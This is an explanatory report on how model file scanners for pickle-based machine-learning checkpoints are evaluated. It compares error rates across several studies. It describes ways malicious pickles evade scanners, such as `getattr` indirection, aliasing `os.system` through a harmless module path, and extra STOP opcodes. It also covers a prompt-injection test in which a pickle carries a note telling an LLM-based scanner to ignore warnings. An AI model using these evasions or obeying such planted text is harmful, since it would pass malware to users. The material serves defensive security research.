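# How often model file scanners raise false alarms and miss malicious files

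## What model file scanners check and how their errors are counted

A model file scanner is a program that inspects a saved machine-learning model for code that would run when somebody loads the file. Most people who use such models download them, usually from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts millions of models. Many of those models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, found pickle files in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories that had appeared between July 2025 and June 2026. The newer figure leaves out older models, which people still download.

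A scanner can flag a harmless model, which someone then has to investigate or give up on, or it can pass a malicious model as safe, which the user then loads. Studies report widely different figures for both errors, even for the same tool. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what a scanner checks and how each study counts errors from its output.

### How loading a pickle runs code

Python's official *pickle* documentation warns against ever loading a pickle from an untrusted source, because a malicious one can run arbitrary code as it loads. A pickle is a sequence of small instructions (opcodes) that Python reads in order, keeping intermediate results in a pile of values called a stack. Most instructions only add a number, a piece of text or a list to the stack. But GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL make Python import a named function or class and place it on the stack, and REDUCE takes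 a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. A function or class that a pickle can name and invoke in this way is known as a callable, or a "global" in some papers.

Ordinary libraries need this mechanism. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. Its tensor class (a tensor is an array of numbers) has a method, `__reduce__`, which returns a weight-reading function and the name of the file to read. Python writes both into the pickle when it saves the object, and calls the function with that file name when it loads the object. Python doesn't check that the function has anything to do with rebuilding a tensor, so an attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns `os.system`, which runs shell commands, and a command of their choice.

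Python stores a function in a pickle by name, without its code, so a pickle can call only functions that already exist on the machine that loads it. This restriction offers almost no protection, because the built-in function `exec` runs any Python code it receives as text. *Pickle Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's hub documentation, demonstrates this with a harmless file. The example starts with a pickle that holds a one-sentence message for a friend. A few instructions are then inserted before the message, which import `exec` and call it on a line of text containing a print command. Anyone who loads the file sees an unexpected line on the screen and then receives the message intact. With a different line of text, the same instructions could delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

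### Finding the pickle inside a checkpoint

A downloaded checkpoint (a saved model file) is usually an archive containing one or more pickles rather than a bare pickle. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, now saves a ZIP file with a pickle named `data.pkl` inside. Older versions used a TAR archive or several pickles stacked end to end. The Python package index (PyPI) page for the scanner *Fickling* lists eight PyTorch layouts in all. Joblib, a library often used to save smaller statistical models, can compress a pickle in half a dozen ways.

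The framework's own loader can find the pickle in each case. A scanner generally uses its own code to find it, and where the two differ, the scanner may examine the wrong bytes or none at all while the framework loads the file normally. A file's name is a poor guide to its format. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, note that a file ending in `.bin` can be a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, a bare pickle, or an archive in TorchScript, another PyTorch format. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files whose endings suggested pickle but for which Hugging Face showed no valid scan result. They found that 685 contained pickles and 580 did not need pickle to load, and they could not reach the remaining file.

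A scanner can flag a file, pass it, or fail to reach a verdict. The third outcome considerably complicates the statistics.

### What the scanners compare

The tools that recur in the studies are static scanners, which read a file without loading it. Three of them, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, work mainly by extracting the names of the callables in a pickle and comparing them with a list. They differ in what the list contains and how they treat names that are not on it.

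ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist, a list of callables that trigger an alert. A callable that isn't on the list passes. According to the tool's documentation, *ModelScan*, it reads a file one byte at a time and looks for signatures of unsafe code. It also covers two formats of the TensorFlow and Keras frameworks.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the pickles that users upload, has a list of safe names and a list of unsafe ones. It uses them to sort imports into safe, suspicious and unsafe, according to *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026). It classes names on neither list as suspicious. The hub displays the imports next to each file and highlights those that look suspicious. Hugging Face describes the lists as best-effort and tells users that the final judgement is theirs.

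Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, is harder to classify. Researchers usually call it the allowlist scanner, which accepts only listed callables and flags everything else. In its announcement, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the company argues that nobody can write a complete denylist, because it would have to cover every dangerous import in virtually every Python library. Its engineers instead reviewed the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and added the harmless ones to an allowlist. An import qualified only if it could not run code or lead to code running, read or change object attributes, fetch further Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. The engineers argue that a pickle built only from such imports cannot carry an exploit.

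That allowlist takes effect when a file is loaded, and only if a programmer has switched it on. Fickling also has a general safety check that grades a file without loading it and relies partly on a denylist. GitLab's *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026), a security advisory, reports that three modules were missing from Fickling's list of unsafe modules. Because of this gap and a second bug, the check rated a pickle that could read files on the machine "likely safe". A result for "Fickling" may therefore concern either the allowlist or the safety check. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist that admits only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`. That does not seem to be a list drawn from 3,000 real models.

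Several other tools serve as comparisons. ModelAudit, from the software company Promptfoo, is a static scanner with more than 40 format-specific modules, according to its PyPI page. Some of its alerts concern known vulnerabilities in particular software versions, so an alert doesn't necessarily mean that someone planted code. ClamAV is a general antivirus program that looks for signatures of known malware. Hugging Face runs it on every upload but says that it "doesn't cover pickle exploits". VirusTotal collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines. Ohayon and colleagues computed a fingerprint of each file and checked whether any engine had ever flagged a file with that fingerprint, without uploading the files themselves. This lookup can catch only exact copies of files that VirusTotal already has on record, so it is a poor test of what the engines would find if they scanned the files.

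Hugging Face also displays verdicts from two commercial scanners. One is Guardian, Protect AI's paid product, which Hugging Face says scans the files of public repositories alongside the hub's own tools. The other is from the software company JFrog. Its selling point, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, is that it parses the code it finds in model weights and looks for signs of malicious use, since such code is not always malicious.

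A restricted loader refuses any callable outside an allowlist. It does this by replacing `find_class`, the Python function that every import in a pickle passes through. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, derives a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library from the library's source code. A false alarm from a restricted loader prevents the user from loading a working model, while one from a scanner only produces a warning. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had at least one model that needed a callable the weights-only unpickler refuses.

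### The same name in an attack and in an ordinary model

Lists of names have a problem that editing them cannot fix. The standard example is `getattr`, a built-in Python function that takes an object and a name and returns the object's attribute with that name. An attacker can have the pickle import a harmless-looking module and then call `getattr` to fetch a dangerous function from it, so the dangerous function never appears among the imports.

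Ordinary models call `getattr` too. Qin and colleagues traced how Python loads YOLO11, which belongs to a widely used family of models that detect objects in images. Its pickle uses `getattr` to retrieve the `forward` method of the model's detection module, a routine step in rebuilding the model. Another uploaded model uses `getattr` to look up fixed training options. Ohayon and colleagues point out that `training_args.bin`, a very common file in which the Transformers library stores training settings, also calls `getattr`. They report the same problem with `functools.partial`, a function that fixes some of another function's arguments in advance.

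If an attack pickle and a YOLO model import exactly the same names, a rule that checks only names will give both the same verdict and get one of them wrong. ModelScan and PickleScan have `getattr` on their denylists, so they flag the YOLO model, but removing it would let the attack through. The makers of a denylist can choose which error to accept, and Trail of Bits openly accepted false alarms when it barred every import that can read an attribute.

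The argument proves that errors will occur, but not how many. If few harmless models needed ambiguous callables, a list of names could still do very well, and Trail of Bits bases its case on the observation that most popular models use the same few imports. How far that holds for a given set of test files has to be measured. Tools that try to avoid the dilemma look at how a callable is used. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, simulates loading, records the arguments and later use of each questionable import, and has a language model judge that record. Ali and Case built a tool that runs the model being checked and watches its requests to the operating system.

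### From graded verdicts to yes or no

Most error statistics require a yes or no for each file, but many scanners grade their results on a scale, so someone has to decide which grades count as an alarm. ModelScan ranks its findings as critical, high, medium or low. Fickling has a five-step scale: likely safe, suspicious, likely unsafe, likely overtly malicious and overtly malicious, according to *Fickling*, from the documentation of DefectDojo, a program that imports scan reports. Hugging Face labels the results of its pickle scan "safe", "caution" or "unsafe".

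The choice of which labels count as alarms can affect the alarm rate more than the choice of scanner. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 files from popular recent repositories. Of these, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The alarm rate is 0.2% if only "unsafe" counts as an alarm, and 34% if "caution" counts too.

Studies differ in what they count as a detection. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue in a ModelScan report, whatever its severity, and treated a file as malicious on VirusTotal if even one engine had ever flagged it. Qin and colleagues converted each tool's output to yes or no according to the output's documented meaning. People who use the tools also have to choose which results count. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* describes a strict setting for ModelAudit that counts warnings as failures, while a sample configuration from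 Promptfoo rejects models only for critical issues.

Misreading exit codes, the numbers that a program returns when it ends, is a smaller source of error. ModelScan returns 0 for a clean file, 1 if it found something, 2 if the scan failed and 3 if it received no file of a type it supports. A test script will count codes 2 and 3 as clean results if it checks only for 1, or as alarms if it checks only for 0, even though ModelScan never examined those files.

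Software versions matter as well, because developers keep changing the lists. Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan 0.0.30, whereas Ali and Case tested version 1.0.4.

### Counting the errors

With a yes or no for each file, a study can compare the scanner's verdicts with its own labels, the ground truth. There are four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a malicious file that the scanner flags, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious file that it passes. A false positive (FP) is a benign file that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign file that it passes. The usual measures follow from these counts:

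- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign files that the scanner flags.
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of malicious files that it passes.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged files that are malicious.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious files that it flags, which equals 1 − FNR.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
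- Scanning coverage = files with a verdict / all files.

Some papers print a "true positive rate" and a "true negative rate" instead. The first is recall and the second is 1 − FPR.

In an invented study of 100 benign and 10 malicious files, a scanner reads all the benign files and flags 10 of them. It crashes on two of the malicious files, flags six and passes two. Coverage is 108/110, or 98.2%. If the study leaves out the two crashes, the FPR is 10/100 = 10% and the FNR is 2/8 = 25%. Precision is 6/16 = 37.5%, recall is 6/8 = 75%, and F1 is 12/24 = 0.50. The study could instead count a crash as a pass, since the scanner raised no alarm, or as an alarm, since a careful user would not load a file that crashes the scanner.

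| | Crashes left out | Crashes count as passes | Crashes count as alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FN | 6 / 2 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 2 |
| FP / TN | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 |
| FPR | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| FNR | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| Recall | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The scanner did the same thing in all three columns, yet its false negative rate is twice as high in the middle column as in the last. If the scanner had crashed on benign files instead, counting the crashes as alarms would have raised the false positive rate.

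The F1 score can mislead because it ignores true negatives and depends on the mix of files. A useless scanner that flags all 110 files in the example has perfect recall, a precision of 9% and an F1 of 0.17. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the same scanner would have an F1 of 0.67. Precision also depends on the mix and falls steeply where malware is rare, as it is on public hubs. The formulas for FPR and FNR do not include the mix.

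Studies differ in how they count crashes. Qin and colleagues exclude failed scans from every measure except coverage. This separates wrong verdicts from missing ones, but it favors scanners that fail on the hardest files. PickleScan has a false negative rate of zero in their main test, although it could not open seven of the attacks. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, yet their four counts for Fickling add up to all 336 files in the test set. The counts must therefore include the failed scans, but they do not distinguish files that Fickling misjudged from files it could not read.

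## Tests on labelled collections of real models

A study can measure false alarms and misses directly if it has a collection of real malicious and harmless files, correctly labelled. Three research groups have built such collections, mostly from files on Hugging Face, and run scanners on them. In their tests, the share of harmless files that ModelScan flagged ranged from 4.9% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from how the groups chose their files and which results they excluded when calculating the rate.

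| Study | Tool it introduced | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | PickleBall | 252 | 84 |
| Ohayon and colleagues | SafePickle | 648 | 79 |
| Qin and colleagues | DITTO | 959 | 92 |

The collections are not fully independent, because Qin and colleagues included all 336 of PickleBall's files in their own.

### Popular models and known malware

Kellas and colleagues assembled their files to test PickleBall, the loader that derives an allowlist from a library's source code, so they picked the libraries first. They searched Hugging Face for the most downloaded pickle models whose documentation told users to load them with a particular library. They reviewed the top 400 by hand in about two hours and accepted 16 libraries. Each library had to return its models as objects of a known class, because PickleBall uses the class to work out what a file should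 contain. They then gathered 252 models for these libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month.

They treated the 252 models as benign mainly because many people use them. They also looked at scanner results and examined unexpected callables that the restricted loaders blocked. They acknowledge that one of the models could still be malicious.

Half of the benign files come from two libraries, sentence-transformers (76) and YOLOv11 (51). Three libraries supply one file each. Ten models from the publisher BAAI appear twice, in the same version, because two of the libraries can load them. Including them twice makes sense for a tool that writes a separate allowlist for each library, but a scanner reads the same file twice.

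Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from two earlier searches of Hugging Face. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes one of them, which used a scanner called MalHug. Its developers ran it for three months on a copy of the hub at the Chinese company Ant Group. MalHug reconstructs the code in suspicious files, traces whether sensitive data or outside commands reach a dangerous function, and looks for known malicious patterns. It found 91 malicious models, 76 of them in pickle formats. One model, `star23/baller10`, connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled that address a command shell on the user's machine. Some of the others were demonstrations by security researchers that did no direct harm.

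Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) carried out the other search in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They studied the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on the hub and counted a model as malicious if it did something dangerous, such as opening a network socket or running a command. Their tool, which Kellas and colleagues call ModelTracer, loads a model and records what it does.

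Kellas and colleagues built the last two malicious files themselves, to get past scanners. One writes to a file of the attacker's choice through `pathlib`, a standard Python module that was missing from ModelScan's denylist. The other calls `os.system` but imports it under the name `torch.serialization.os.system`. This works because PyTorch's `serialization` module imports `os`, and ModelScan checks only the harmless module at the front of the name.

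The group ran two scanners and two restricted loaders on all 336 files. For the loaders, refusing a benign model counts as a false positive, and refusing a malicious one counts as a true positive. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts.

| Tool | TP | FN | FP | TN | FPR | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 9 | 16 | 236 | 6.3% | 10.7% | 0.86 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 40 | 0 | 252 | 0% | 47.6% | 0.69 |
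| Weights-only unpickler | 84 | 0 | 95 | 157 | 37.7% | 0% | 0.64 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 0 | 51 | 201 | 20.2% | 0% | 0.77 |

One sentence in the paper states that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but its table and another sentence both give 16.

ModelScan has the best F1 score even though it let through nine malicious files and both loaders stopped all of them. The F1 score gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, which few users would do.

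Kellas and colleagues found three causes for the nine misses. Five files call functions that are not on ModelScan's denylist. Three files use functions such as `numpy.load()` to fetch a further payload while the model is loading, and ModelScan doesn't detect that payload because it never loads anything. The remaining file contains several STOP instructions, which mark the end of a pickle. ModelScan stops scanning at the first one and misses the payload after it.

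That last file is a debatable miss, because Python's own loader also stops at the first STOP. The payload would run only if another malicious pickle loaded the file in an unusual way. ModelScan's misses also include the two files that the group built. Without those two, it missed 7 of 82 files, or 8.5%.

ModelTracer missed so many because it raises an alarm only when a model starts a program, opens a socket, makes a network connection or changes a file's permissions. Malware that reads or overwrites files does none of these things. This narrow set of triggers probably also helps explain why ModelTracer raised no false alarms.

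The false positive rate of the weights-only unpickler depends entirely on which libraries the researchers picked. It rejected every model from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11) and accepted every model from the other twelve. Its 37.7% rate is therefore the share of the 252 files that come from those four. If each library had equal weight, the rate would be 25%. In the same researchers' wider survey of popular repositories, 15% contained at least one rejected model.

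PickleBall's refusals are also concentrated. Its analysis starts from the class of the model the user expects to load, then adds the classes of everything stored in that model and the functions their `__reduce__` methods return. This produces a list of callables that a pickle may import and a shorter list of those it may call. If a file imports something else, the loader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only when something uses the dummy. Many models load despite gaps in the list because the missing parts are leftovers from training, such as optimizer settings.

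YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent naming. For example, the allowlist contains `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the file refers to `models.common.Conv`. Without the 63 YOLO models in the collection, PickleBall would have refused 7 of 189 benign files (3.7%) and the weights-only unpickler 32 (16.9%). The researchers also edited the source code of five libraries by hand because their analysis software could not process the original versions.

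Later papers describe the collection differently. *ShadowPickle* (2026), which compares several test sets, criticises this one for being frozen at a point in time and says it has only two malicious models. Kellas and colleagues built two themselves, but the collection also includes 82 from the hub, which that count omits. Ohayon and colleagues list 255 benign and 82 malicious files.

### A collection in which two scanners cleared nothing

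Ohayon and colleagues gathered 727 files from Hugging Face and labeled them without relying on any scanner's verdict. They wrote a tool, Pickle2py, that turns a pickle into Python code without running it. The tool uses part of PickleScan to find the pickles inside a file and part of Fickling to translate their instructions. The researchers then inspected the code for operations that loading a model does not require. They found 79 malicious and 648 benign files.

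This method is better than trusting popularity because the code shows what arguments each function receives. A reader can see whether `getattr` fetches a training option or a function that runs commands. But Pickle2py can only translate what PickleScan finds and Fickling can parse, so it helps little with files that are packed in unusual ways.

The group used the labels to train and test SafePickle, a classifier that ignores the names of callables altogether. For every type of instruction *i*, SafePickle computes its share of all the instructions in the file:

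*f*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times instruction *i* occurs, and the sum runs over all types of instruction. If 20 of a pickle's 1,000 instructions are REDUCE, the share for REDUCE is 0.02. The best version of SafePickle feeds these shares to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The idea is that a file with an inserted payload has a different mix of instructions from one that only rebuilds a model.

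The table gives the published results, converted to error rates. Its last column shows how many files each row must be based on for the published percentages to be consistent with one another.

| Tool | FPR | FNR | Published F1 | Files behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle (random forest) | 3.1% | 12.5% | 90.0% | 146 |
| PickleScan | 100% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 727 |
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 18.7% | at most 722 |
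| Fickling | 14.3% | 42.9% | 62.8% | 77 or 154 |
| ClamAV | 0.2% | 96.2% | 7.2% | 727 |
| VirusTotal lookup | 0.2% | 92.3% | 14.0% | about 490 |

PickleScan and ModelScan flagged every benign file they scored, which would be very unlikely if the files were ordinary models. Hugging Face's pickle scan, which runs PickleScan, labels about two thirds of popular recent files "safe", so a random sample of 648 files would have contained hundreds that pass.

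The paper does not explain how the group selected its benign files, beyond naming fields they come from, such as computer vision, language processing and decision support. PickleScan flagged all of them, but the same version under the same scoring rule cleared 93% of PickleBall's benign files, so the difference must lie in the files. The most likely explanation is that the researchers drew their benign files from those the hub had already flagged, perhaps to study false alarms. If so, the 100% rate results from that choice and does not show how often PickleScan flags harmless models in general.

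Harmless files that look suspicious are easy to find on the hub. *Models Are Codes* lists 3,853 uses of suspicious functions in pickle models, of which 3,775, or 98%, are `getattr`. Its researchers checked the arguments to `getattr` and found no malicious use. A collection of flagged pickle files will mostly contain harmless models like these.

The same explanation may not be enough for ModelScan. It also cleared none of PickleBall's benign files in tests by Ohayon and colleagues, but it had cleared 94% of them in earlier tests by Kellas and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues counted any reported issue as a detection, which should not by itself cause an alarm on every file. Something else in their setup may have turned clean reports into alarms.

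Fickling's figures are consistent with each other only if it returned a verdict on 77 or 154 of the 727 files. Ali and Case found that Fickling could not parse PyTorch archives, which would explain why so many are missing. Its F1 score of 62.8% is the best among the existing scanners in the paper, but covers about a fifth of the files at most. ModelScan's perfect detection rate also leaves out some malicious files. If it had flagged all 727 files, its F1 score would have been 19.6%, and the published 18.7% is possible only if it gave no verdict on at least five of the malicious ones.

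VirusTotal's detection rate is very low because files were looked up by fingerprint. No engine can have flagged a file that nobody has ever submitted, but the group's rule treats such a file like one that dozens of engines have examined and cleared. The published rates seem to rest on 52 malicious and about 435 benign files, and the group may have set aside some unknown files as failed lookups. Either way, the result measures how much of this malware somebody had already reported.

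SafePickle's own F1 score needs correcting before it is compared with the others. Its random forest classifier was tested on 16 malicious and 130 benign files held back from training. It flagged 14 of the malicious files and raised four false alarms. With only 16 malicious files, one more miss would have raised the false negative rate by about six percentage points. These counts give an F1 score, as defined earlier, of 82.4%. The published 90.0% matches the average of that score and a second F1 score that treats the benign files as the target. The scores for PickleScan and ClamAV are not averaged in this way. Doing so would raise ClamAV's score from 7.2% to 50.8%, even though it caught only three of the 79 malicious files.

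SafePickle's score of 82.4% is still better than those of the existing scanners on these files. But if the benign files are mostly ones that a scanner had flagged, the classifier learned to tell malware from harmless models that look suspicious, so its false positive rate on ordinary models could be quite different.

### Judging how a callable is used

Qin and colleagues wanted a scanner that can tell a harmless `getattr` from a dangerous one without a person reading the code. They tested their tool, DITTO, on a benchmark they call PickleBench. (*ShadowPickle* gives the same name to a different set, with 3,000 malicious and 1,000 benign models.)

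DITTO's PickleBench has four sources. The largest is a set of 685 pickle files that came from popular repositories and had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. The second is a set of 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 706 by hand, instruction by instruction, and found nothing malicious. They then added PickleBall's 336 files, relabelling one from malicious to benign, and nine attacks they made themselves. Seven of these attacks follow designs that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, hiding the pickle in archives or compressed files that scanners do not open correctly. The other two replace the name of a dangerous function with a number, which Python looks up in a table that the pickle has just altered.

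DITTO lets the framework's own loader open the file and takes over when Python would start to interpret a pickle, so it does not have to locate the pickle itself. It then interprets the instructions, carrying out routine ones, such as those that build lists and dictionaries, as Python would. It checks imports against the allowlist of PyTorch's weights-only unpickler. When a pickle imports something outside that list, or tries to call or change it, DITTO creates a placeholder for the result instead of performing the operation, and records the operation and its inputs. If a later instruction uses the placeholder, DITTO creates another one and links the two.

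The result is a log of what would have happened during loading. In the tests, these logs averaged about 255,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. DITTO shortens them to an average of about 28,000 tokens by tracing back from each questionable operation and keeping only the steps that contributed to it.

A language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the standard version) reads the shortened log. It is instructed to treat a file as malicious if the file runs anything beyond what is needed to load the model's structure and weights. It describes how the file uses each questionable callable, then rates the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious" and gives its reasons. An import outside the allowlist therefore prompts a closer check but does not decide the verdict.

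One of the malicious files, `bsidesSF-gordon-ramsey`, produces a log of 258 steps, and DITTO keeps two of them. Those two steps show that the pickle imports and calls `eval`, a Python function that runs code supplied as text, and DITTO rates the file likely malicious. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flag the weather model `aifs-single-2.0`, which uses `functools.partial`. But the log shows that the model uses this function only to fix some settings for layers of its neural network, and DITTO rates the file likely benign.

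Qin and colleagues ran the three existing scanners once each and DITTO three times, because language models do not always give the same answer. The table shows the results, with DITTO's averaged over its three runs.

| Scanner | Scanning coverage | FPR | FNR | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
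| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

Fickling flagged nearly everything because almost every real model imports something outside the short default allowlist the group used. Ohayon and colleagues had measured a 14.3% false positive rate for Fickling, but they tested different files and used its rule-based safety warnings.

DITTO raised 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven cases, the language model's rating contradicted its own description. For example, it described an NVIDIA model as a normal reconstruction with no malicious behavior, then rated it likely malicious. In the other 13, the log did not contain enough information to show that an operation was harmless, and the language model defaulted to the cautious rating. With full logs instead of shortened ones, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO could not finish eight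 of the files.

These are by far the best results in the three studies, but the test favored DITTO. Of the 1,051 files, 715 come from the group's own investigation of where existing scanners fail. That investigation shaped DITTO's design, so DITTO should do well on those files. The other 336, from PickleBall, are a more independent check.

An attacker who knows about DITTO could also add text to the pickle telling the language model that the payload is safe. In a preliminary test of this, Qin and colleagues hid a malicious call among more than 800 harmless steps, with a note telling the reader to ignore warnings. DITTO still flagged it, but they say more sophisticated attempts might succeed. They also tried two other language models and found that the verdicts depend on which one is used.

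### Counting the files that did not scan

The DITTO study leaves failed scans out of its error rates, so a malicious file that a scanner cannot open does not count as a miss. The number of failed scans can be worked out from the published figures. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe, and its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it gave a verdict on only 83 of the 92 malicious files. Fickling could not read any of the nine attacks that the group built, which also leaves 83 files, so its miss rate of 1.2% corresponds to one miss. PickleScan could not open the seven attacks hidden in archives and compressed files, and its F1 score suggests that it may have failed on an eighth malicious file.

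| Scanner | Malicious files scanned | Passed as safe | Not scanned | Published FNR | FNR with unscanned files as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 83 | 7 | 9 | 8.4% | 16/92 = 17.4% |
| PickleScan | at most 85 | 0 | at least 7 | 0% | at least 7/92 = 7.6% |
| Fickling | 83 | 1 | 9 | 1.2% | 10/92 = 10.9% |
| DITTO | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0/92 = 0% |

ModelScan's rate doubles, and PickleScan no longer has a perfect record. The last column applies to a download system that blocks only the files that raise an alarm. For a user who loads only files with a clean report, the only misses are the seven files that ModelScan passed, or 7.6% of the 92.

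A cautious user who also rejects files that a scanner fails to scan will see more false alarms. ModelScan flagged 37 of the 750 benign files it scanned, which gives the published false positive rate of 4.9%, and returned no result for another 209. Rejecting both groups means rejecting 246 of 959 benign files, or 25.7%. PickleScan and Fickling failed on so few benign files that counting those failures as false alarms would hardly change their rates.

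### Files chosen because of a scanner's verdict

Malware on the hub is rare. MalHug's developers found 91 malicious models among 705,991, about one in 7,800. At that rate, a researcher would have to read the code of roughly 600,000 randomly chosen models to find 79 malicious ones. In practice, researchers have to use a tool to select candidates, so the collection will lack any malicious models the tool misses.

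Using a scanner to collect the malicious files it is tested on can make its measured false negative rate much too low. Suppose that a hub holds 100 malicious files and ModelScan would flag 60 of them, so its actual false negative rate is 40%. A researcher who collects only the files that ModelScan flags will measure a rate of zero. If a second tool adds ten files that ModelScan misses, the measured rate becomes 10/70, or 14%.

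A similar selection bias affects two of the three collections. *Models Are Codes* explains that MalHug's preliminary filter was built on Fickling and ModelScan, so a malicious file that neither tool flagged would probably not have reached MalHug's deeper analysis. Kellas and colleagues later tested ModelScan on files that had come through this filter, and Qin and colleagues tested both ModelScan and Fickling on the same files. The selection did not exclude every file that ModelScan misses, since ModelScan missed seven of the 82 files that Kellas and colleagues took from the hub. MalHug used two tools, and ModelTracer finds malware by its behavior, without a list of suspicious names. Still, the false negative rates of ModelScan and Fickling on these files probably understate their rates for malware in general.

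For benign files, this bias is reversed. If a study picks harmless files because a scanner flagged them, that scanner's false positive rate is 100% by construction, and similar scanners will also do badly. This probably happened in the SafePickle collection, and it certainly happened with the 21 files in DITTO's PickleBench that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe", since that label comes from PickleScan. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling flagged all 21.

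These files make up only 2% of the benign set, but they account for 21 of ModelScan's 37 false alarms. ModelScan raised no false alarms on the files it managed to scan among the 685 without a Hugging Face result. The other 16 must have come from PickleBall's files, which matches the count in the table Kellas and colleagues published. Without the 21 files, ModelScan's false positive rate in the DITTO study drops from 4.9% to 2.2%.

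Qin and colleagues chose the 685 files because the hub had no valid scan result for them. All 209 benign files that ModelScan could not scan are among these, so its coverage on an ordinary mix of models is probably higher than 79.3%. The benchmark also leaves out the 5,840 files in the researchers' survey that Hugging Face had labeled "safe". If those files are as harmless as the label suggests, including them would have lowered PickleScan's false positive rate far below 28.7%.

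Samples built to defeat scanners raise the false negative rate, and researchers choose how many to include. PickleBench contains seven attacks that none of the three existing scanners can open. If Qin and colleagues had made 20 such attacks instead, ModelScan's false negative rate, counting unscanned files as misses, would be 29/105, or 27.6%. Its published rate, which excludes unscanned files, would still be 8.4%.

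## One collection tested again by later studies

Three later groups have run scanners on the files that Kellas and colleagues collected to test PickleBall. Ohayon and colleagues report separate results for this collection, as do Ali and Case, and Qin and colleagues included it in their larger benchmark. Because the files are nearly the same each time, very different results for the same scanner are probably due to the tool's version, its settings, or how the researchers turned its output into counts.

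| Scanner | Malicious caught, Ohayon and colleagues | Benign flagged, Ohayon and colleagues | Malicious caught, Ali and Case | Benign flagged, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 100% | 100% | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| PickleScan | 97.2% | 7.5% | 79 of 84 (94.0%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| Fickling | 88.2% | 42.9% | 2 of 84 (2.4%) | 252 of 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | not tested | not tested | 82 of 84 (97.6%) | 91 of 252 (36.1%) |
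| ClamAV | 26.8% | under 1% | not tested | not tested |
| VirusTotal lookup | 7.7% | 7.2% | not tested | not tested |

The two studies roughly agree about PickleScan. They disagree completely about ModelScan's false alarms and about Fickling's ability to catch anything.

### Which files the researchers counted

Ohayon and colleagues list 255 benign and 82 malicious files, whereas Kellas and colleagues had 252 and 84. Ohayon and colleagues may have left out the two malicious files that Kellas and colleagues built themselves, which would explain the lower count. They do not explain the three extra benign files. These differences matter little because three benign files can change a false positive rate by only slightly more than one percentage point, and two malicious files can change a detection rate by about two points.

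A larger number of malicious files, about 11 of the 82, seem to have dropped out later but before scoring, perhaps because the group's software could not read them. PickleScan's published detection rate of 97.18% matches 69 files out of 71, and no other total up to 82 gives that rate. Its F1 score of 86.79% fits the same 71 malicious files and all 255 benign ones, and ClamAV's detection rate matches 19 out of 71. If PickleScan had missed all 11 dropped files, it would have caught 84% of the malicious files instead of 97%.

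One of the labels is also wrong. Ali and Case examined a file named `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, which the collection lists as malicious, and found no payload in it. All the static scanners they tested passed it, so each has one correct verdict counted as a miss. Without that file, ModelScan misses 8 of 83 malicious files, PickleScan 4 and ModelAudit 1. PickleBall's own loader does slightly worse after the correction, because it refused the file. Ali and Case kept the original label in their published counts because changing it would not change the tools' ranking.

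### ModelScan: three results that agree and one that doesn't

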